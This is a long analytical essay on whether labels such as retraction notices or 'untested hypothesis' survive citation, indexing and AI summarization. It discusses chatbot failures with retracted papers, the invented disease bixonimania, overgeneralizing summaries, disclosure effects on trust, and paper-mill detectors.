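A better label probably doesn't explain the difference. Almost three quarters of the works citing Wakefield did so to dispute or criticize him, and many scientists had attacked the study long before the journal acted. People who cite a paper as an example of bad science already know its status and have a reason to mention it. This is discouraging for AI-generated speculation, because hardly any guess about a protein will become famous.

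Even among the 493 works that mentioned a retraction, 38% did so only in the text and left the reference list entry unmarked. Software that collects reference lists would have recorded these as ordinary citations.

### Where the label drops off

Some authors never see the retraction, partly because of how databases are designed. Suelzer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Web of Science added "Retracted Article" to a paper's title, so the words remained when a researcher downloaded the record into reference-management software. PubMed put a banner on the record's web page but didn't change the title, so the only sign of the retraction in a downloaded record was an entry in the publication-type field, which many people would overlook.

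Journals also differed in whether their downloaded records showed a retraction. *JAMA* printed "retraction" in red across the article's page, but the word didn't appear in the downloaded record. *The Lancet* put the word in the title, so the record included it. A reference saved before a paper is retracted won't show the retraction unless the software checks for updates, as Zotero had recently begun to do.

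Databases also disagree about which papers have been retracted. *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared Crossref (which registers identifiers for publications), the Retraction Watch database, and the citation indexes Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 items that at least one source listed as retracted, all four listed only 1,593 (3%).

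The 3% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because an index can't mark a paper it doesn't contain. Four perfectly accurate indexes with different holdings would still disagree about most of the list. A fairer measure counts only the items that an index contains but fails to mark. By that measure, the indexes disagreed on 10,512 items, or 21%. Scopus failed to mark 32% of the listed items it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

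Some of the remaining disagreement arises because indexes also mark items as retracted when they are not. Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items by hand and found that 57% were retracted publications and 29% were retraction notices, the short announcements a journal publishes about a withdrawal. If one index wrongly marks a notice as retracted, another that correctly leaves it unmarked appears to have missed a retraction.

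Later work suggests the problem has persisted. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, rebuilt the list in July 2024 with the same method. A related dataset by Salami concerns 208 items that were missing from the new list although Crossref still covered them, so their status had to be checked manually on publishers' websites. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extends the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items. Agreement is still low, even though the study counts only items that each database covers, which removes the main objection to the 3% figure.

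Suelzer and colleagues recommend marking the retraction in the article's title. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* (Er-Reguyeg, Boudry and Mouriaux, 2024) offers a small test of this remedy, following 151 retracted articles on eye diseases across publishers' websites and other platforms. Publishers had put the retraction in the title of 74 articles, left it out for 71, and removed the other six from their sites.

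Google Scholar and Web of Science were significantly more likely to show an article as retracted if the publisher had changed its title to mark the retraction, but other platforms were not. Articles with marked titles did not receive significantly fewer citations after retraction than those without (the median was one in both groups, p = 0.217).

This is weak evidence that title labels don't work. Most of the articles received too few citations to show much difference, and nobody assigned the titles at random. Among the more heavily cited articles, there is slight evidence that labels do work, since the upper quartile was 3 citations with a marked title and 6.25 without. A much larger study might find an effect, because the ophthalmology figures rule out only one large enough to show up in 145 articles.

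### AI tools as readers of retracted papers

A growing number of people encounter papers through AI summaries, so a label also has to reach software. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, selected 217 articles that had received heavy media attention. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or other known problems. In September 2024 they gave ChatGPT 4o-mini (July 2024 version) each article's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to assess the research quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

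The prompt didn't ask about retractions, so the model might have left out information it had. In a follow-up test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, at least in part, and 1.1% called the claim false. The model endorsed, for example, the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species is based on a single forged fossil, and the paper about it was retracted in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious for claims about Covid-19.

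That model is now old, but newer ones working without a web search have also done badly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three downloadable models directly whether 161 of these high-profile articles had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, early enough to be in the training data. When a model gave the right answer, its detailed explanation was usually wrong. The models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of answers about unretracted articles.

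Chatbots wrongly flag valid papers as retracted more often when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 study in which Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots. Their list mixed retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, with papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. Some chatbots may have relied on the author's name.

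AI tools connected to the web or to a database of papers could look up whether a paper has been retracted. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited in the Retraction Watch database and five retracted very recently. For each article, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarize the article, say whether it had been retracted, and say why.

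| Tool and version | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted articles included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |

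The bottom three are the tools sold specifically for research. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer in five failed the whole set and "heavily criticized" did not count as "retracted". With 15 articles, the differences among the general chatbots may well be due to chance, but the gap between them and the research tools is less likely to be. MIT Technology Review found similar problems in June 2025, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It asked questions based on 21 retracted papers, and Consensus drew on 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA on 17, Perplexity on 11 and Elicit on 5, all without a warning. Some of the companies have since made changes.

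The results depend a lot on the question asked. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o mentioned the retraction in about half of its answers, and Grok 3 in about a third. DeepSeek-V3 never did, but it rarely found the papers and made up references in 82 of its 93 answers. Models are probably more likely to mention a retraction when asked to identify a particular study than when asked to score an abstract.

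### Labels that reach the tool but not the answer

To find where the warning disappears, the librarian Aaron Tay tested tools that retrieve papers and then write an answer from them. The tests, reported in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, used one well-known retracted paper and one obscure one. In scite, the ordinary search page marked a paper as retracted, but the AI assistant built on the same database summarized it without a warning. Undermind mentioned the retraction only when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

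A word in the title may therefore influence software more than it influenced the researchers who cited the ophthalmology papers. Thelwall's 2026 test offers slight support for this. Three articles in his comparison group turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text reported this in eight of nine cases when asked a direct question. But when Tay uploaded a PDF with a large retraction stamp and asked for a summary, neither OpenAI's o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the stamp.

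OpenAI's and Gemini's "deep research" modes, which search the open web at length, flagged both papers. They found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure one. Scopus AI left the well-known paper out of its results, which Tay thinks is the safer default. He recommends that other tools check every paper against the Retraction Watch data and insert the warning with ordinary code, rather than rely on a language model to include it.

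The newest models named in these tests date from 2025, so the exact percentages probably don't describe the tools of late 2026. More recent evidence is anecdotal. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It called one study "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. When asked about immunology, it offered a paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version, and two bad answers cannot give an error rate, but they do show that the problem had not gone away.

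Chauhan proposes a standard score for AI systems that write whole papers. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. A manuscript with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.95. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction does not lower the score. Retractions are so rare that a system that ignored them might still score about 0.998 across the whole literature, so the test is informative only on topics where retractions are concentrated.

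### How far retraction resembles a label for speculation

Hsiao and Schneider found that about 55% of the retractions in their data came within two years of publication, but one came after 45 years. They also found more than twice as many citation contexts from before the year of retraction as from after it, and nobody corrects the papers that contain those earlier citations. A speculation label would be there before the first citation, so every copy could include it. In this respect, labels could probably work better than the retraction studies suggest.

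In other respects, retraction studies are too optimistic. A retraction is a serious warning that gives an author an obvious reason to drop a reference, and journals, indexes and a dedicated database publicize it. The label "untested hypothesis" is neutral and gives no such reason, since citing a hypothesis is acceptable. The mistake is to cite it as a finding, which no index can detect from a reference list. Counts of post-retraction citations have a milder version of this problem because, as Thelwall and colleagues point out, journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the findings in those papers may be sound.

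A retraction also applies to a whole paper, which has a single record in each database. Speculation is often one sentence in a discussion section, and PubMed has no field for labeling individual sentences. A label for speculation should change once somebody tests the claim, whereas journals seldom reverse a retraction. The indexes in these studies did not reliably record even a single, nearly permanent change of status.

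The "may" in the myositis paper is the closest thing in these studies to a label for speculation. It was neutral, it was there from the beginning, and it was in the sentence that later authors cited. Researchers still dropped it, in at least one case when describing their own earlier work.

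## Experiments: planted claims, machine summaries and readers shown AI labels

Greenberg had to reconstruct the spread of the myositis belief from old papers, but someone who invents a claim knows from the start that it is false and which warnings came with it. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. She wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how a chatbot can turn a loose mention on the web into medical information.

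### A disease that does not exist

Osmanovic Thunström's team described an invented disease, bixonimania, in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and described software that recognized the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and reported a randomized trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes. Chris Stokel-Walker covered the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, in "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on his report.

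Both papers are full of signs that they are fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", his university does not exist, and the listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The statement "this entire paper is made up" comes right after the 92% figure in the first paper. The participants in the second are described as "fifty made-up individuals".

Neither abstract contains a plain statement of this kind. A specialist could still have caught the hoax there, because both abstracts give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is the range from green to red. The second also mentions skin types "Q and Z" on a scale that has only six types, numbered I to VI. A reader without that knowledge would have had to read as far as the methods or results. Both pages carried the server's standard notice that the paper was not peer-reviewed, but that is also true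 of good preprints.

Within weeks, chatbots were describing the invented condition as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. At the end of that month the first preprint was only a few days old and the second did not exist yet, so some of these answers may have been based only on the blog posts.

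In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data, since AI companies train their models on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. But training and releasing a model usually takes months, so a chatbot that picks up a new word this quickly more likely found it through a live web search. A search tool can read a warning label as soon as someone adds it to the page, while a model that has already learned the claim needs retraining or a fresh search.

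When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Other answers came in response to questions that named the disease.

In November 2024 bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in India. Patients with mild circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones 6.6 hours. In the discussion section, right after blaming screen time, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

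This resembles the protein X case. The researchers had found a correlation in real patients, and the fake paper contained a mechanism for it. At the start of the preprint's abstract, the disease "is hypothesized to be linked" to blue light, but the *Cureus* version omits the word "hypothesized".

*Quo Vadis?* (2026), which discusses the limits of AI in science, states as fact that the researchers who spread bixonimania were relying on AI output. They may well have been, but they could also have found the preprint through an ordinary web search for blue light and dark circles. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), does not mention AI. It says the editors lost confidence in the work because three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

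*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the second hoax paper on 10 April, a few days after the *Nature* report and almost two years after posting it. The page is now headed *Withdrawn* (2024), so anyone who cites the paper will see the label in the title.

### What one invented disease can show

This single case shows that an obvious fake can get past several chatbots, three authors and a journal's checks, but not how often this happens. In her interview, Osmanovic Thunström describes questioning the chatbots informally, with no fixed set of prompts and no count of how many answers mentioned the disease. She also guesses that other manuscripts cited the hoax and that reviewers caught them. If so, the published literature wouldn't show it, because references removed during review never appear there.

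The experiment also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether it matters where a warning appears. Researchers could test this by inventing 40 diseases and putting the warning in the title of ten papers, in the abstract of ten, deep in the methods of ten, and nowhere in the rest, then asking every chatbot the same questions about each disease. But that would put 40 fake diseases into the scientific record, and even one was risky enough that Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients beforehand about how to limit the harm.

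A false claim is also unusually easy to plant when it uses a new word. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a search for it could return only the hoax. A false claim about asthma would appear among thousands of real papers. AI-generated hypotheses probably fall in between, since the disease and the protein are usually well known but the proposed link may have a single source.

ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine. After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. These corrections are weak evidence that chatbots have become better at spotting fakes, because by then the web was full of news stories explaining the hoax, and a chatbot only had to find one. News coverage also made Wakefield's retraction well known, but an ordinary guess about a protein will never get that kind of attention.

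### Summaries that claim more than the paper did

Nearly all the warning signs in the bixonimania papers were outside the abstract, and a summary is even shorter. It can drop a "may" or the details of who or what the researchers studied. "Among 30 men over 60 with disease Y, those with more protein X had worse symptoms" easily becomes "protein X worsens disease Y". The shorter sentence includes women and younger patients, whom the researchers didn't study, and states a causal effect that they didn't test.

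In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. They also compared machine summaries with digests written by experts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The three worst, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

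Asking a model to be accurate therefore helps little, and Belem and colleagues found the same for instructions to keep a finding's certainty unchanged. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and testing new models for overgeneralization before people rely on them.

They also noticed that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. That was in spring 2025, and it would be rash to assume the same trend holds for the models of late 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns against this kind of extrapolation, and estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI go from a finding about particular models to a claim about AI in general. Overgeneralizing is evidently common in research papers too, so a fair test of machine summaries needs to compare them with human ones.

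Evidence from 2026 is less direct because it comes from studies of somewhat different questions. In the most encouraging study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered structured questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no invented or distorted information, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted information seven times.

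However, the larger models left out more than the smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. Peters and Chin-Yee think that overgeneralization comes from leaving out the details that limit a conclusion. So a model can score zero for distortion and still produce a summary that is too broad. A structured question also helps the model by specifying which detail to report. If the question is how many patients took part, the answer will include the number, but a response to "summarize this paper" may omit it.

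*ScientistCrew* (2026) found the same weakness in papers that AI agents had written from scratch. Human raters checked five finished papers by hand. The most common errors were sentences that read like a fair summary but claimed more than the experiments had tested, usually one or two per paper. In two of the papers by ScientistCrew, a system in which several agents write and check one another's work, the raters found no mistakes in 260 numbers and three errors in 86 claims.

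The extra checking did not help much with this. On two tasks where both ScientistCrew and a single agent wrote a paper, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text along the way. The proposed explanation is that the automated auditor compares each sentence with a list of the paper's claims, so if a claim on the list is too broad, a sentence that repeats it passes. Five papers is a very small sample, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect any checker that works from a summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

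Models may also be less critical of broad claims than people are. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or experts did. These conclusions included generics, sentences like "exercise improves sleep" that don't specify for whom, how much or how often. The paper allows that a model draws on more of the literature than any one person does, so its higher ratings may sometimes be justified, but no literature could justify them for an untested hypothesis.

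If rewriting preserves numbers better than limits, a fixed entry such as "tests so far: 0" might preserve a claim's status better than an adverb in the sentence. None of these studies tested this.

### What readers make of an AI label

A label that survives all this must also be useful to its reader. Most research on AI labels has tested whether people trust the labeled text, or its author, less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) report the largest set of results. In each of their 13 experiments, people and organizations who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. They attribute this to a feeling that using AI was not quite legitimate, and found that the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it accurate. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work and several similar studies, including one in which readers rated identical texts much more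 favorably when the label said "Human" than when it said "AI".

Akpinar and colleagues then ran an experiment on research abstracts. Their 69 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most held or were working toward a doctorate. The abstracts came from 150 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers written before ChatGPT existed. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, a version edited by a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one the same model wrote from the full paper. The researchers told half of the participants which kind they were reading, and the other half had to guess.

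The guesses were no better than chance. Participants were right in 35 of 98 cases, and they took 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for purely human work. The average trust scores, on a scale from −2 to 2, look like this:

| Who wrote the abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human author | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human author, then edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

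Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing the origin raised trust in all three kinds of abstract, contrary to the earlier research. That is generous for the AI-written abstracts, whose score rose by only 0.03 and went from the highest of the three to the lowest. The statistics reported for the table test whether each score differs from zero, not whether knowing the origin differs from guessing it. The ranking among readers who guessed may well be due to chance, because the scores are close and the sample is small. The ranking among readers who knew the origin is better supported. When asked to choose among three versions of a paper's abstract, 55% of them picked the one with AI editing, while readers who had to guess showed no clear preference.

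The comparison is also weak because the survey repeatedly asked the "undisclosed" readers to guess who had written the text, so they were not reading normally. Akpinar and colleagues describe them as acting like detectives, searching the abstracts for odd phrases. People skimming abstracts probably don't do this. So the experiment may show that labeling a text is better than making readers suspicious of it, rather than better than simply leaving it unlabeled.

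The conflict with Schilke and Reimann may arise partly because people were judging different things. Their experiments concern trust in whoever used the AI, while the abstract study concerns trust in a piece of text and the research behind it. Another study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that labels made no difference to how far people trusted the text, but writers who had used AI seemed less qualified and less hardworking. This would be awkward for labeling, because a label helps readers but harms the reputation of the author, who decides whether to attach it.

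These labels all identify who wrote a text, but none discloses that an AI system proposed a mechanism nobody has tested, which is a more serious admission. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. The respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary for only three tasks, including proposing new hypotheses, and rarely necessary for others, such as editing a paper for readability. They also thought it more necessary when the AI did most of the work, which is probably when authors find disclosure most embarrassing.

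### When honesty costs more than silence

Disclosure always loses an author some trust, *d*. An author who keeps quiet loses a larger amount, *e*, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *q*. An author who cares only about reputation will therefore disclose only if *d* is less than *q* × *e*.

The guessing results from Akpinar and colleagues give a rough idea of *q* when readers have only the text. Readers correctly identified 3 of the 33 AI-written abstracts, or 9%. At that rate, the penalty for getting caught would have to be eleven times the penalty for disclosing before honesty became the better policy. Even 9% overstates readers' ability to detect AI writing, because they also called 3 of the 32 human-written abstracts AI-written. An accusation based on style would therefore be almost no evidence, and an author could deny it. The chance of discovery is probably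 lower still for a hypothesis, because a chatbot's idea leaves no stylistic trace once a biologist has put it into her own words.

Real authors are not this calculating, and many disclose because they think it right or because the journal requires it. Fear of losing trust may not be the main reason for silence. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that people stay silent because they have decided for themselves that their use of AI was appropriate, or because they regard it as too normal to mention. Removing the penalty would not persuade someone who never thought there was anything to disclose. But the penalty still discourages disclosure, most strongly among people who would otherwise have been honest.

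### Claims without a label

Incomplete labeling can also change how people read unlabeled material. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in 2020 and named it the implied truth effect. They showed people online true and false political headlines. One group saw fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false ones, and a control group saw none. The warnings modestly lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings also rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than the control group did. The same thing happened in a second experiment, when people chose which headlines they would consider sharing.

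This is reasonable. A headline without a warning may have passed a check or may never have been checked, and the reader can't tell which. As long as some unmarked headlines have passed, the missing warning is weak evidence in their favor. People go wrong when they overestimate how much checking has been done.

The same calculation applies to AI-generated speculation. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanisms in discussion sections come from an AI system and nobody has tested them. If authors label half of the 20, 90 unlabeled mechanisms remain, and 10 of them (11%) are AI-generated speculation. A reader who believes 95% of authors comply will expect only 1 of 81 unlabeled mechanisms (about 1.2%) to be AI-generated speculation, and so will underestimate the risk by a factor of nine. Without any labels, the same reader might have kept the correct figure of 20% in mind and been more careful.

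Labeled and unlabeled guesses are unlikely to be equally good if only honest authors use labels. An author who writes "an AI system suggested this and we have not tested it" has at least thought about where the idea came from and how much support it has. Paper mills and careless authors will leave the label off, so the worst material would look the most trustworthy. If labeling also hurts honest authors' reputations, some of them will stop doing it.

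It is uncertain how far these findings about headlines apply to scientists. Pennycook's participants were members of the public judging political news, and the warnings came from outside fact-checkers. An author's disclosure is voluntary, and a scientist who knows this has less reason to think that an unlabeled claim has passed any check. The machine-learning experts who had to guess in the abstract study suspected AI involvement in every kind of abstract, including the human-written ones, so they were not treating a missing label as proof of human authorship. But the survey had prompted them to consider whether AI was involved, and they know the technology far better than most biologists do.

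Scientists reading outside their specialty are more like the people reading headlines. They see a short statement with a reference, have no time to check it, and rely on whatever signals are available. Banchhor and colleagues apparently accepted a preprint as an adequate source even though its text described the participants as made up. Readers probably already treat some missing labels as signals, since most people assume a paper without a retraction notice is sound. To test whether missing speculation labels have the same effect, researchers could give biologists versions of one discussion section with none, half or all of its speculative sentences labeled, and ask which statements they would cite as established.

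Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when they also marked some of the true headlines as verified, because a headline with no mark now looked like one that nobody had checked. The abstract study offers some indirect support for this approach. Readers who knew the origin saw a label on every abstract, including the human-written ones. Trust increased for the human-written abstracts and did not decrease for the AI-written ones.

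For claims in papers, the equivalent would be to label tested claims as well as untested ones, so that a missing label means "status unknown". This takes much more work than marking only the guesses, since most sentences in a paper are not guesses and somebody would have to classify them all. Careless or dishonest authors could also misuse the new label, since writing "supported" next to an untested claim is as easy as leaving it unlabeled.

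## Detection studies: paper mills, invented references and machine-written text

If careless and dishonest authors leave labels off, journals and databases could try to find the unlabeled material themselves. Existing programs each screen papers for a particular trace of fraud or AI use, such as a strange phrase, a reused image or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. How well such a program could replace labels depends on how closely its trace is tied to AI-generated speculation.

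### Strange phrases

Paper mills often copy published text and run it through paraphrasing software so that plagiarism checks won't detect the copying. Such software may swap words for synonyms without recognizing technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". Researchers call these tortured phrases. *Tortured phrases* (2021) found them mainly in computer science, and its first searches suggested that major databases contained several thousand affected papers.

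The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener to look for tortured phrases. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, it searches 130 million articles every week with nine detectors, some for known phrases and others for signs of careless AI use. A person then checks each match, partly because articles about tortured phrases also contain them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper on such phrases in data visualization, predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes them. Human checking limits false alarms, but the matches don't show how many fraudulent papers the screener misses.

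Even a nonsense phrase can have more than one origin. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s that were digitized with "vegetative" in one column joined to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

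Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The phrase in a recent paper may therefore have come from a language model, a mistranslation or another paper. It can't have come from GPT-3 in the papers from 2017 and 2019, because GPT-3 was released in 2020.

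Publishers didn't agree on what the phrase meant either. Elsevier first defended it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. Snoswell and colleagues point out that screening tools can catch only errors that somebody has already noticed. Tortured phrases will probably also become rarer, because a modern language model can paraphrase a paragraph without replacing "forest" with "timberland".

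### Formulaic papers from a health survey

A paper's design can make it suspicious even when every sentence is normal. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of people in the United States. Anyone can download the data and use free software to extract and analyze it. The latest release has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 possible pairs, and each pair could be the subject of a paper on the pattern "A is associated with B".

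Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched two indexes for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and kept papers that linked a single factor to a health condition. A third settled disagreements. This left 341 papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

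This search finds papers that fit a template, which is not in itself misconduct, so it has no error rate in the usual sense. Suchak and colleagues say they do not attribute any individual paper to a paper mill. The timing suggests that some authors used AI, but the method can't show which ones.

Suchak and colleagues also tested how well some of the claims held up. Twenty-eight of the papers each reported a statistically significant link between depression and one factor, such as vitamin C intake or blood pressure. None of these papers adjusted for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests together, only 13 links remained significant. The p-value for a Mediterranean diet, for example, rose from 0.039 to 0.161. The correction may be too lenient, since it counts only the published tests. If researchers tested 300 factors and published only the 28 significant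 results, fewer than 13 links would remain significant after correction.

Many papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of them studied the index's link with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. A researcher who can choose the years has more chances to find a low p-value.

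Repetition is another sign. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same outcome as at least one other paper. Three pairings of factor and outcome had six papers each. The yearly number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

### Papers that resemble paper-mill products

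In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that classifies text, to recognize templates without a list of phrases. They trained it on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database links to paper mills, and on an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model scores every sentence of a paper's title and abstract, then uses the average score to determine whether to flag the paper.

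In a first test on 551 papers not used to train it, the model correctly flagged 87% of the paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 genuine ones (4%). In a second test, it flagged 87% of 3,094 papers that experts on image manipulation had listed as suspect, and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 genuine papers (1%). Scancar and colleagues then used the model to screen 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them (9.9%), and the yearly share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

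The probability that a flagged paper came from a paper mill depends on how common such papers are among submissions, as well as on the detector's error rates. If 2% of 10,000 submissions come from paper mills, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 180 of the 200 paper-mill papers and 98 of the 9,800 genuine ones. About 65% of the 278 flagged papers would be true cases, and an editor who rejected all of them would reject 98 genuine papers.

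The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all papers that come from paper mills. The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of paper-mill papers.

| Share of papers from paper mills | True cases among flagged papers, if 1% of genuine papers get a flag | True cases among flagged papers, if 4% of genuine papers get a flag |
|---|---|---|
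| 0.5% | 31% | 10% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills, about 30% of their model's flags are wrong. That estimate matches the higher false-alarm rate, from their first test, but under those assumptions the model should have flagged nearly 13% of the literature, and it flagged 9.9%. With the same false-alarm rate, flagging 9.9% implies that about 7% of papers come from mills and roughly 40% of the flags are wrong. With the lower false-alarm rate, from the second test, it implies that about 10% of papers come from mills and only 8% of the flags are wrong. Depending on which test is the better guide, roughly 20,000 to 110,000 of the flagged papers did not come from paper mills.

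Most of the genuine papers in the two tests came from four leading journals, including *Cell*, or from institutions in Norway, Sweden and Finland, so they were not typical of ordinary papers. A genuine but modest paper from a small hospital probably looks more like a paper-mill product than a paper in *Cell* does, which would make the real false-alarm rate higher. The model flagged few papers from the early 2000s, which is somewhat reassuring, but paper mills' favorite topics, such as microRNAs, were barely studied then.

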